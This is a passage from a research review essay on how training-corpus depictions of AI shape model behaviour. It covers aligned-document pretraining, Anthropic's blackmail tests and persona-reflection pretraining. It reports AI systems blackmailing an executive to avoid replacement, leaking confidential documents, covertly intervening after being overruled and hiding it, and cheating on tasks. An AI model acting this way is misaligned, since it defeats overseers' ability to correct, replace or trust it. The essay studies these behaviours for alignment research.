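Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their post-trained models on about 730 million more tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. They had argued for working on pretraining partly because of earlier evidence that models drift back towards their pretrained behaviour, but they saw no such drift. Each model kept roughly the rate it had at the end of post-training.

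Harmful fine-tuning had a much greater effect. The researchers trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports recommendations to see whether they would become broadly misaligned, as earlier models had after training on insecure code. All four main models did, and the aligned documents did not consistently protect against this. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model whose corpus described aligned AIs recommended "absolute censorship". The documents had changed how the model portrayed an AI by default, but a fairly small amount of contrary evidence about the character changed it again.

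### Filtering compared with adding documents

Adding aligned documents lowered the rate of misaligned choices much more than filtering did. With both, the base model made misaligned choices on 4% of the matching questions, compared with 9% with aligned documents alone, but most of that advantage disappeared after post-training. Tice and colleagues therefore advise developers to add good examples before they try to remove every bad one. Filtering at this scale is difficult and throws away useful text.

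Their explanation is that a filtered model's training data contains almost no examples of an AI facing a serious temptation. Many of the aligned documents describe the tempting option and give the AI's reasons for rejecting it. In terms of a persona prior, filtering only removes evidence about how AIs behave, whereas the added documents provide evidence for a particular character.

A personality test supports this account. The models answered questions about how they would respond, as AIs, in everyday situations, and were scored on traits such as agreeableness and psychopathy. On most traits the filtered model was closer to random answers than the other models were, and it scored higher than the unfiltered model on the undesirable traits. Tice and colleagues think it had learned little about how an AI should behave. So training on a corpus with almost no discussion of AI doesn't make a model's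 portrayal of AI neutral in every respect. The filtered model gave vague answers on the personality test but tended to choose the aligned action in the scenarios.

The aligned documents barely affected the ordinary personality traits, which suggests their influence was fairly narrow. Their content also mattered a lot. In separate runs on filtered text, the researchers tried two collections of fiction about good AIs. One contained 5,219 rewritten public-domain stories, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The other contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous being whose name was an invented symbol. Neither worked nearly as well as the main set of documents. The stories about the invented being improved on the unfiltered model, but only when the prompt told the model it was that being.

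The researchers offer two reasons for the weak results. Much of a story is plot and scenery, so it contains less information about how an AI behaves. The main documents also resembled the test questions much more closely than the stories did. The second reason is a problem for any claim that depictions of AI in general shape a model's conduct. If 28,872 stories about a virtuous being hardly improve a model's answers to safety questions, stories about wicked AIs may not worsen those answers much either.

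### The effect on capabilities

Tice and colleagues tested the post-trained models on seven standard benchmarks. The unfiltered model averaged 49%. The model trained on documents about aligned AIs throughout averaged 45%, and the two models given such documents late in training averaged 47%.

Some scores fell by more than the average. In the model trained with aligned AIs throughout, the score on a set of easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, it fell from 66% to 55%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. But the model trained with misaligned AIs throughout did just as badly on PIQA and averaged 46%, so the loss probably has little to do with the AIs' good conduct. It may come from the extra synthetic text, the changed order of the documents or chance.

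### Larger models and more post-training

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written before this experiment, sets out the main case against the hypothesis. The group had been accused of contributing to the problem because it produced *AI 2027*. It argues that pretraining has only a minority influence on a model's values. Claude, for example, mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be and not like the Terminator. The group expects pretraining's influence to shrink further as developers spend more of their computing power on reinforcement learning. It sees reinforcement learning as the greater danger, because a model rewarded for solving hard problems may learn to treat every rule as an obstacle.

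AI Futures Project accepts that self-fulfilling misalignment can occur under the right conditions. It discusses an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model on invented documents saying that Claude often cheats on tasks by exploiting how they are scored. The model then cheated more than one trained on documents saying that Claude never does. Post-training that dealt with the model's conduct removed almost all of the difference. The group also points out that the researchers added the documents by fine-tuning, which makes them far more prominent than they would be in the middle of a huge corpus. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, documents had stronger effects when they came late in training, which fits this objection. The lasting benefit of aligned documents in that experiment is evidence against the broader claim that post-training matters much more, at least for small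 models with modest post-training.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a partial replication with a larger model and training closer to commercial practice. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model and trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents, a second on 230,000 of the misaligned ones and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning problems. They left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the documents.

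On the original multiple-choice questions, the model trained on aligned documents did best of the three and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and all three models chose the aligned action much more often.

The order did not hold on other tests. OpenAI used seven conversational tests, which covered deception, harmful advice and the sabotage of oversight, among other things. The model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents scored about the same on five of them. The aligned documents gave better results on a blackmail scenario, and the misaligned documents gave better results on a test of concern for human well-being. Both models did at least as well on all seven tests as the model with no extra documents. In tests where the models acted as agents, some of which tempted them to break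 rules secretly or to cheat on impossible coding tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

If the model had simply copied the AIs in the misaligned documents, it would have done worse on the conversational tests. OpenAI's researchers suggest that any discussion of alignment might make the subject more prominent to a model, so that it learns good conduct faster in later training. They also raise the less welcome possibility that such documents make a model better at recognising when it is being tested.

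This replication found the same ranking as the original on the multiple-choice questions, but it suggests that the effect is narrow. Documents about an AI's choices changed the model's answers to questions about similar choices, but made no consistent difference to what it did in other kinds of conversations and tasks. The replication used about 340 million tokens of documents, all inserted after pretraining, so it doesn't test whether more documents spread through pretraining would have a wider effect on a model of that size.

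## Claude's blackmail in tests and its attribution to stories about evil AI

The best-known claim that fiction has shaped a chatbot's behaviour is about blackmail. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, running a fictional company's email, would blackmail an executive to stop the company replacing it. A year later Anthropic attributed the behaviour to pretraining, particularly to text about hostile AI. If the diagnosis is right, the corpus can still determine what a post-trained assistant like Claude does in situations that its post-training didn't cover.

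### The 2025 test

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes a scenario in which the model plays Alex, an AI that reads and sends email for a firm called Summit Bridge. Its instructions make serving American interests its primary goal. It then reads emails saying that the firm is adopting a more global strategy and that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and install a system with different aims. Other emails reveal that Kyle is having an affair. Nobody tells the model to threaten him, but the researchers wrote the emails to make the alternatives look hopeless. Colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind, and the people who could overrule him can't be reached.

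Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. Anthropic gave the same scenario to 15 other models, and most of them used it at least some of the time. The table shows ten of the 16. In the replacement-only version, the model had no assigned goal and its replacement had the same aims as it did.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goal | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
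| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone. They had revised the prompts repeatedly to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehave, so the rates are not a fair ranking of developers. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people".

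These models presumably learned from much of the same public web text, which could explain why models from so many companies resorted to blackmail. But shared text can't explain why the rates varied so much. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 come from the same developer, yet one resorted to blackmail more than five times as often as the other.

### Anthropic's diagnosis

Anthropic published its diagnosis in May 2026 as a short post and a longer technical one. In the technical version, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, consider three explanations:

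- The training that was supposed to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had rewarded such behaviour by mistake.
- Other parts of post-training, such as those meant to improve its capabilities, had generalised badly.
- Safety training had gaps, and in those gaps the model fell back on its pretraining prior, meaning the expectations about AI characters that it had learned from its corpus.

Anthropic's short post *Teaching Claude why* narrows the possible explanations to two, faulty rewards in post-training or a habit from pretraining that post-training had failed to remove. Both the post and the longer version conclude that pretraining was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model used no tools, whereas the blackmail test has it act alone with an email account. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats the prompt as the opening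 of a dramatic story and does what it predicts an AI in such a story would do.

Several experiments support the idea of a gap. Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its post-training on a smaller model, focusing on the safety data. The rate of misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off early in training, so the existing safety data hadn't caused the problem, but it didn't fix it either. Kutasov and colleagues then added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to some of the safety exercises. Models trained on these modified exercises improved faster on the tests, even though the exercises never required the tools.

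In a related test, an AI has an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, although the rate was still fairly high for Claude. Post-training seems to have tied some of the model's good conduct to the character named Claude. That fits the persona selection model, but it doesn't show where Sonnet 4 got its expectations about the other characters.

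To change those expectations directly, the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. After further training on ordinary chat transcripts, this model misbehaved significantly less often than one that had only the chat training. Kutasov and colleagues say that the stories were not specifically about blackmail and did not target the test scenarios, which makes the improvement more impressive, although The Next Web (2026) reported that the characters in Anthropic's new training data faced "the same kinds of cornering scenarios" as the model in the test.

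The evidence against the other two explanations is less complete. Kutasov and colleagues trained three of four versions of a smaller model on documents about the constitution, then ran reinforcement learning on all four. The three kept their lead over the fourth, which also improved. This is good evidence that safety training was not rewarding blackmail. But the reinforcement learning tasks all targeted harmlessness, so the experiment can't show whether training for capabilities had contributed to the blackmail.

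The technical post's appendix offers a better argument against capability training as the cause. A model trained without constitution documents blackmailed more than 60% of the time after supervised fine-tuning on generic chats, before any reinforcement learning of its own, so the high rate didn't require rewards for solving hard problems. However, the chats came from a production run of reinforcement learning, and the model may have picked up some habits from the one that wrote them.

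### What the reported percentages measure

News reports have repeated two sets of figures from this work. Both are in the technical post, but they measure different things.

Three tests gave Claude Sonnet 4 opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it took them 22% of the time on average. Kutasov and colleagues first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted a similar temptation, which lowered the average only to 15%. They then generated new answers with an added instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They deleted the instruction before training the model on these answers, which discussed ethics more openly. With the best such instruction, the average fell to about 3%.

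In a third set of training examples, a user describes an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, with no AI in danger. Training on 3 million tokens of this material worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, which had reduced the average to about 1%. It also led to better results on a broader check of the model's conduct.

The other widely quoted drop, from 65% to 19% of runs, is in the rate of blackmail alone. It came from training the model on a large collection of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on stories about well-behaved AIs. Kutasov and colleagues expect a larger collection to reduce the rate further.

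Later Claude models did better because Anthropic combined several methods. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test. Kutasov and colleagues say that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on scenarios much like the test, so Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of good character. Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmailed, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

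Even a model with a perfect score can act against its instructions in other tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) put newer models in a simulated AI company. In the scenario, the model had objected to an experiment that it believed would stop an AI from saying that it withdrew consent, but its managers overruled it and scheduled the experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 intervened without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team each time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 and hid what it had done in 11 of them. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produced failures, so these rates don't indicate how often models would do this in normal use.

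### The secret goal of making paperclips

When Marks and colleagues began a sentence about Claude Opus 4's secret goal, the model completed it with a goal of making paperclips. This reply is the clearest sign that a post-trained Claude can draw on stories about AI. The goal comes from a thought experiment in which an AI given the harmless-sounding task of making paperclips turns all available resources into them. Marks and colleagues find it "extremely implausible" that anything in Claude's post-training would have encouraged this goal. Post-training strengthens behaviour that earns better ratings or solves more problems, and wanting paperclips does neither. But the training corpus contains many discussions of AIs with this goal, and since the model has learned that the Assistant is an AI, paperclips are a likely completion for a sentence about its secret goal. Assistants early in post-training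 also sometimes say they want to take over the world to make more paperclips, according to Marks and colleagues, who don't mention supplying the start of the sentence in those cases.

The same argument is much weaker for blackmail. A paperclip goal is useless in training, but avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task, since a system that is switched off can't finish its work. Training that rewards a model for getting past obstacles could teach it to resist replacement, even if its corpus had no stories about AI. The paperclip reply shows that Claude can draw on stock AI characters, but separate evidence is needed to show whether it was playing one when it blackmailed Kyle.

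### How firmly post-training holds a model to the Assistant

Anthropic's explanation works only if a post-trained model can act like characters other than the one its developers trained. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as editor, oracle and ghost, using five different instructions for each role. They then averaged the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it writes, for each role it played well enough and for its answers as the ordinary Assistant.

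Lu and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from theatrical or fantastical characters, such as bards, tricksters and ghosts, to professional ones, such as consultants and reviewers. The ordinary Assistant was close to the professional end. They defined the "Assistant Axis" as the difference between the Assistant's average and the average of the other roles, which gives nearly the same direction as the main one.

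Pushing the activations away from the Assistant made the models more willing to take on other identities. Stronger pushes often produced a mystical, theatrical style of speech. Some conversations moved the models in the same direction without any intervention, particularly those in which the user was in distress or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature. In one example, Llama drifted so far over a long conversation that it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within their normal range reduced such responses without harming the models' abilities.

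Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training steers a model towards one region of its range of personas but "only loosely tethers" it there. The axis that leads towards the Assistant persona also seems to exist before post-training. When they ran the base version of Gemma on text written by the post-trained version, they found nearly the same main directions in both models. In base models, moving along the axis towards the Assistant promotes helpful human types such as coaches and consultants.

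This makes a return to pretrained characters plausible, but it doesn't confirm that one occurred in the blackmail test. The study didn't include Claude, and the models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and other well-defined tasks. Processing a company's email looks more like those tasks than like a conversation about the model's nature, at least until the model reads that it is about to be wiped. Also, many of the characters at the far end of the axis are bohemians, hermits and bards, not evil machines. Researchers could measure an open model's position on the axis while it reads Alex's emails. If it blackmails Kyle without moving away from the Assistant, the problem is in the Assistant's own character rather than a shift to another one.

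### The dispute over evil-AI stories

Anthropic publicly claimed more than its experiments showed. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". In the technical post, Kutasov and colleagues say only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction.

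Simon Lermen objected to the stronger statement in *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* (2026). "Hyperstition" is his word for what Turner calls self-fulfilling misalignment. Lermen accepts that models learn to portray characters in pretraining and that some misconduct probably comes from this. But he argues that a model could learn blackmail in pretraining without learning it from stories about evil AI, because the corpus also contains many examples of people blackmailing each other. The model could have been portraying an employee angry about losing a job.

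He also points out that the ethical advice worked better than the stories about good AIs. Commenters replied that the best remedy needn't act on the original cause, since enough training in ethical reasoning could overcome a habit whether it came from science fiction or elsewhere. They are right, but the same reasoning limits what the stories can prove. Adding good AI characters reduced the blackmail, which shows that depictions of AI can affect it, but not that bad AI characters caused it. Tice and colleagues' controlled experiment comes closer to testing this, because they removed text about AI as well as adding it, but their models were small and answered multiple-choice questions.

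Self-preservation can't be the whole explanation either. Another of Anthropic's 2025 scenarios made clear that the company would not replace or restrict the model, but the company's plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal. All 16 models leaked confidential documents to a rival in at least some runs, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 57% of them.

### Explanations that don't need evil AI

The scenario may account for much of the behaviour. An affair, a deadline and an unreachable boss are common together in thrillers but rare in a real inbox. Anthropic acknowledges a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the rule that a gun shown in the first act should go off later. The model may have used the affair because stories seldom introduce such a detail without using it.

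A model that matches its training corpus would show this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a thousand documents that look like a company's email is fiction, and that this combination of events occurs in one in a hundred of the fictional documents and one in a million of the real ones. A document with these events is then about ten times as likely to be fiction as to be real, so the model should predict that the affair will matter to the plot, whether Alex is an AI or a person.

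Anthropic's results also show that the blackmail rate depended heavily on the details of the plot. When the model had no assigned goal, GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to zero and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 79% to 25%. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) describes an experiment by Gomez in which ten models' blackmail rate fell from 38.73% to 1.21% when they could refer the matter to an independent outside channel. But the details of the plot don't explain all of the blackmail. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86% of runs with no goal to protect, and some models invented rules that permitted self-preservation.

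Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before acting. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it said it was in an evaluation. This is evidence against the idea that it misbehaved because it thought nothing was at stake. The model could still have been continuing a story, because characters in thrillers believe their situation is real. Its stated reasoning also may not reflect how it reached its decision.

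Human emotion is another possible source. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to IT Brief Australia, an early, unreleased version of that model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. (This figure is unrelated to the 22% average for Claude Sonnet 4.) Strengthening the representation of "desperate" raised the rate, and strengthening that of "calm" lowered it. Desperation is common in text about people, so this fits Lermen's angry employee, but a writer could also make a fictional AI desperate.

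Hryszko proposes that the cause lies in post-training. In his account, one part of it rewards a model for pleasing users and another for suspecting that they mean harm, so the model learns to treat the same person as a source of both approval and danger. It then flatters users under normal conditions and turns to coercion when flattery can't remove a threat. He tested four models in 3,000 trials, changing how the system prompt framed the model's relationship with people but not its goals, instructions or constraints. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro used coercion often enough to measure the effect. It did so in 41.5% of runs with the original framing and 19.0% with the new one.

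But changing a prompt can't show what training caused. A description of a trusting relationship also makes the model more likely to play a loyal AI character instead of a treacherous one, so the persona account predicts the same result. A direct test of Hryszko's theory would compare models trained with and without the conflicting rewards.

Lermen suggests that reinforcement learning may have given the model a weak drive for power, and that the model turned to blackmail because it knew enough about the world to see that blackmail could work. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, the blackmail rate was already high before reinforcement learning, which is evidence against this being the main cause. Reinforcement learning could still have contributed to the behaviour in Claude Opus 4, which had much more post-training than the experimental models.

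Most of this evidence favours pretraining over faulty safety rewards as the source of the blackmail. The relative contributions of fictional AIs, stories about people and the conventions of thrillers are much less clear. Researchers could start to separate these by giving a base model the same emails, but with Alex as a human assistant who is about to be fired. Portrayals of AI would be the likely reason for the blackmail if the AI Alex blackmailed Kyle much more often than the human Alex did, but stories about evil AI would not be needed to explain it if both did so equally often. Researchers could also repeat Anthropic's training with stories about admirable people instead of admirable AIs, to find out whether the improvement depended on the characters being machines.

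## Writing a chosen character into the training corpus

Anthropic gave its model stories about well-behaved AIs only after pretraining. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote a chosen character into the corpus from the first training step. They inserted short comments into ordinary web documents, rather than adding stories about good AIs. In each comment, the character reacts to the text so far. Post-training then makes this character the Assistant.

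### How the character gets into the corpus

The team first wrote a constitution for the character. Its 35 articles cover dignity and rights, harm and safety, honesty, relationships, wellbeing, and the use of power. Article 3.4, for example, allows the character to influence people through evidence and argument but not by exploiting their psychological weaknesses.

The corpus was 500 billion tokens from Dolma 3, a public collection of training text. A classifier scored every document from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). The team selected every document that scored 3 or more, plus a random set of harmless documents of equal total length, so that the character wouldn't appear only beside harmful text. The selection came to 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the total. Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked 975 documents with the top score and rated 61% of them benign. The team accepted such false alarms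 because they only add comments to harmless pages.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a post-trained model, then wrote a comment, which the team calls a reflection, for each document. It received the constitution and the document up to a randomly chosen point, and wrote in the first person about the values at stake, citing articles by number. It had to cite the article on hate speech even for a passing slur, but one short sentence was enough for a recipe. The reflections average 53 tokens and together add 2.7 billion tokens, or about 0.55%, to the corpus.

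The same marker token comes before each reflection and opens the Assistant's turns in post-training. The model trains on the documents and reflections with ordinary log loss, but the loss excludes the marker, so the model doesn't learn to interrupt web pages with moral comments. The team also hid each reflection from the rest of its document, so the model learns to continue the page as if the reflection weren't there.

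Post-training used 300,000 short conversations. The user messages, a tenth of them safety prompts, came from public collections. Qwen used the constitution to write new answers in the character's voice, with the same kind of citations.

### Five versions of the model

Minder and colleagues trained five versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of text, and five versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. All versions had the same post-training. The version given reflections only during midtraining trained on exactly the same ones as the version given them from the start.

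To test whether the models followed the constitution, the team used 678 multiple-choice questions, each with one option that complied and three that did not. In one question, the organiser of a voluntary composting scheme wants more households to join. Urging people not to be the only home on the block that doesn't compost would violate article 3.4, while giving them figures on landfill would comply. The table shows the scores of the smaller models.

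| Version | Treatment of the corpus | Score at 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | No change | 26% |
| Filtered | No loss on harmful documents | 30% |
| Midtraining only | Reflections at the end of pretraining | 28% |
| From the start | Reflections throughout pretraining | 37% |
| Both | Reflections throughout, then again in midtraining | 36% |

Guessing would score 25%, so most of these models had learned little that helped. At 3 billion parameters, the vanilla model scored 55.2% and the model with reflections from the start scored 66.7%. Adding reflections only in midtraining had a minimal effect. On the 217 hardest questions, the model with reflections from the start led the vanilla model by about 18 percentage points and the midtraining-only model by about 14.

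The questions measure moral common sense as well as knowledge of this constitution. A newer Qwen model answered 94% of a sample correctly without seeing the constitution. The small models were therefore still some way from the best possible score, and part of their improvement may have been in general ethical judgement.

The team also used *AIRiskDilemmas*, a public collection of dilemmas written without this constitution in mind. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and can either report them or hide them so that patients keep the drug. The team measured how often each model picked a risky action, such as deception or seeking power. At the smaller size, all five versions did so in 63% to 67% of the dilemmas. At the larger size, the model with reflections from the start did so 18.2 percentage points less often than the vanilla model and about 19 points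 less often than the midtraining-only model.

The exception was dilemmas about resisting human changes to an AI's behaviour or goals, in which the vanilla model chose the risky action least often. This may be because none of the 35 articles says that an AI should accept correction.

The evidence for the large gain on dilemmas is narrower than the number of models, five, suggests. The two versions with early reflections come from one pretraining run and differ only in midtraining, as do the vanilla and midtraining-only versions, which come from another run. The margins of error don't account for chance differences between runs. The gain also appeared only at the larger size, so the team's claim that it grows with scale is based on only two model sizes.

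All these results come from the probabilities the models assigned to fixed options, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely. OpenAI found no consistent effect of documents about AI conduct in conversations and practical tasks. Tests in those settings will require larger models.

### Why early reflections may work better

Minder and colleagues suggest that what a model learns early has lasting effects, and that pretraining covers far more situations than post-training does. Broader coverage can't explain the gap between the early and late versions, since both were trained on the same reflections on the same documents. The difference must come from when and how the model learned them.

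In the early version, the model learned each document and its reflection together, while it was still forming its basic picture of the world. The late version was trained on the reflections only in midtraining, when the corrections to the model were shrinking towards zero. Another of the team's experiments suggests that learning the two together matters. At the smaller model size, they kept the loss on the reflections but removed it from the harmful documents, and the model scored close to the vanilla version on the constitution questions.

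Two other variants, one with comments in the third person and one with plain summaries, also scored close to vanilla, so the gain probably did not come simply from adding clean, well-written text. The results fit the idea that the model learned a speaker with values, which it could later portray.

Early insertion also gave the best results after post-training in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, but it isn't better for everything. All the versions with reflections were harder to misuse than the vanilla model, even when the reflections were added only in midtraining.

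### Persona binding

A character in the corpus doesn't automatically become the Assistant. Post-training could give the Assistant some other persona that fits the example answers, and the values in the reflections would then have little influence. Minder and colleagues call the step that links the Assistant to the intended character "persona binding".

The base models show why this step is needed. When the team gave them the constitution questions as plain text, the 3-billion-parameter model with early reflections scored 52.1% and the vanilla model 49.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the dilemmas, they were 2.8 points apart. After post-training, the gap grew to 11.5 points on the constitution questions and 18.2 points on the dilemmas.

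The answers used in post-training made much of the difference. When the team repeated post-training with the same user messages but the original answers from the public collections, early reflections lost their special advantage on the dilemmas. Results on the constitution questions depended much less on whether the answers matched the reflections. In terms of the persona mixture, ordinary chatbot answers could come from many speakers, but answers that reason in the first person and cite article 3.4 are far more probable from the character in the reflections. Training on them therefore raises that character's weight.

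To test whether the values came from pretraining, the researchers chose five articles and, for each one, removed every post-training example that cited it. The vanilla model never cited the missing article, because it had no other way to learn of it. The model with early reflections cited it 21% as often as it did after full post-training. This is good evidence that something carried over from pretraining, but a model can cite an article about privacy without following it.

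The LessWrong post *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, an earlier report on the smaller models, found that protection against misuse depended heavily on using the same marker in pretraining and post-training. In the later experiments, matching the marker made only a small difference, and matching the answers mattered more. The team still describes binding as fragile. When they trained the finished models on chemistry lessons, all of them did worse on the constitution questions and the dilemmas, although the models with early reflections still did better than the others.

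### A new order of values

Each option in the dilemmas is labelled with the values it favours, such as truthfulness or care. The team treated every choice as a match between values and calculated Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, for 16 values. At the larger size, truthfulness and justice rated highest in both models with early reflections. Learning and creativity rated highest in the other three, and privacy and freedom rated lowest in both the vanilla and filtered baselines.

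The constitution doesn't rank its articles, so the team had Claude Fable 5 sort the 16 values by how strongly the text supports them. Protection, truthfulness, equal treatment and privacy ranked highest. Adaptability, professionalism, learning and creativity, which the document doesn't mention, ranked lowest. The other eight were in between, in no particular order. This settles the order of 80 of the 120 pairs of values.

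The two models with early reflections ordered 75% and 65% of those pairs the same way, and the other models 28% to 32%. Random rankings would average 50%. With only 16 values, none of these figures individually differs significantly from chance, and at the smaller size all five versions ranked the values similarly. The change in ranking is therefore only suggestive, and it depends on one model's interpretation of the constitution.

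### Model Spec Midtraining and later reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues introduced Model Spec Midtraining in 2026. It also teaches a model its intended values before post-training, but late in pretraining. A model spec is a developer's written description of how its model should behave. According to the *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* post, midtraining on documents about the desired values improved the model's behaviour after post-training. Minder and colleagues group the method with Anthropic's constitution documents because both teach the reasons for good behaviour. Minder and colleagues' own reflections add a speaker who applies those reasons to one page after another.

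The post describes its midtraining-only version as closely resembling Li and colleagues' method, and concludes that early insertion was safer. A commenter pointed out that the difference didn't look statistically significant, and one of the researchers agreed. The later experiments reversed the result for misuse but found a clear advantage for early insertion on values. Neither result shows how good Model Spec Midtraining is, because the midtraining-only version used comments averaging 53 tokens, attached to web pages. Documents that explain a spec at length might teach more.

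Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". Their experiments don't support so strong a claim, because the only post-training they tested was training on example answers, without reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved behavior on dozens of benchmarks. The improvement extended beyond the subjects used in training and held up under adversarial pressure. Early reflections may make good values easier to bring out later, but they are probably not the only way to produce those values.

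### A faithful model of a corpus with a declared preference

With the reflections added, the corpus includes 51 million comments by a character whose values the developer chose. The training objective is unchanged and still rewards matching the corpus, not the success of any persona.

Inserting reflections changes the model's predictions mainly after the marker. Suppose the team inserted a reflection into each of the 1,000 toy stories about an AI facing shutdown, just before the AI acts. A matching model would still give resistance a probability of 60%, because the reflection is hidden from the rest of the story. Adding 1,000 stories about AIs that comply, the approach Tice and colleagues took with their aligned documents, would lower it to 30%. After the marker, however, the model trained on the reflections would predict the chosen character's comment and almost nothing else. Reflections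 are only about half a percent of the corpus, but they are all of the pretraining text that follows the marker, and that context is the one that matters when the Assistant speaks.

A base model trained this way can therefore have no preferences and match its corpus, yet still be ready to portray a partial character. The partiality is in the rule the developer wrote into the text, just as Hooker's code favours one group even when people apply it evenly.

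### Who writes the constitution

Minder and colleagues wrote their constitution with the help of several AI agents, and they say Claude's constitution closely inspired it. *Living constitutions* (2026) traces the history of Claude's constitution. Anthropic's first version, from 2023, was a list of short rules drawn from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and DeepMind's rules for its chatbot Sparrow. The current version favours good judgement over rigid rules. Its main author is the philosopher Amanda Askell, who drew on the views of AI researchers who had worked with Claude. One company's document has thus shaped the values in an academic team's corpus. Those values could reach a wider public, because the team plans to use its method in future versions of Apertus, an open Swiss language model.

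AI co-authors bring their own leanings. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI models drafted constitutions, and each model favoured different themes. One model devoted half of its clauses to a theme that accounted for 12% of another model's clauses. Qwen may have influenced the reflections in a similar way, since it had to interpret how 35 short articles applied to millions of web pages.

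*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) objects that publishing a constitution makes it transparent but doesn't give its authors the right to decide. It cites Anthropic's 2023 experiment with principles drawn from public input, which produced a model that showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. The paper takes this as proof that public authorship is technically feasible, and it calls for democratic bodies to write or interpret such principles. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes the less demanding test of whether a pluralistic community could reasonably accept the document, even if not everyone endorses it.

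Most of the articles in Minder and colleagues' constitution, such as those against torture and child abuse, would pass that test easily, but others are more open to dispute. The article on equality supports "counterstereotypical portrayals", and the one on concentration of power supports antitrust law. The team told Qwen to describe disagreements on contested subjects without taking a side, but some of the articles already favor one side.

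### Is a declared preference easier to examine?

Critics can dispute a declared preference directly because it is written down. They can object to article 6.4, count how often the reflections cite it, delete those reflections and train again. The team has released its code, data and models for this kind of work. A preference inherited from the corpus is much harder to trace, as Ceron and colleagues found when they tried to do so for models' political views.

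The declaration describes what the authors intended, but the model learns from the reflections, which hardly anyone has read. Six co-authors reviewed 83 trial reflections, and the team adjusted an AI judge until it agreed with their verdicts about 80% of the time. The team used that judge to help choose Qwen and refine its instructions. The corpus also contains additions that don't follow from the constitution. About one in ten reflections mentions a fact about the character's identity, for an experiment the team later abandoned. The team discloses this in an appendix, but someone who read only the constitution wouldn't know.

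The inherited preferences also remain. Nine in ten documents have no reflection, and their characters are still available to the model if the Assistant's binding to the declared character fails. An examiner now has to study the declared character, the undeclared ones, and the Assistant's link to each. A published constitution makes the first much easier to study but leaves the other two about as hard as before.

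### The case for leaving the corpus alone

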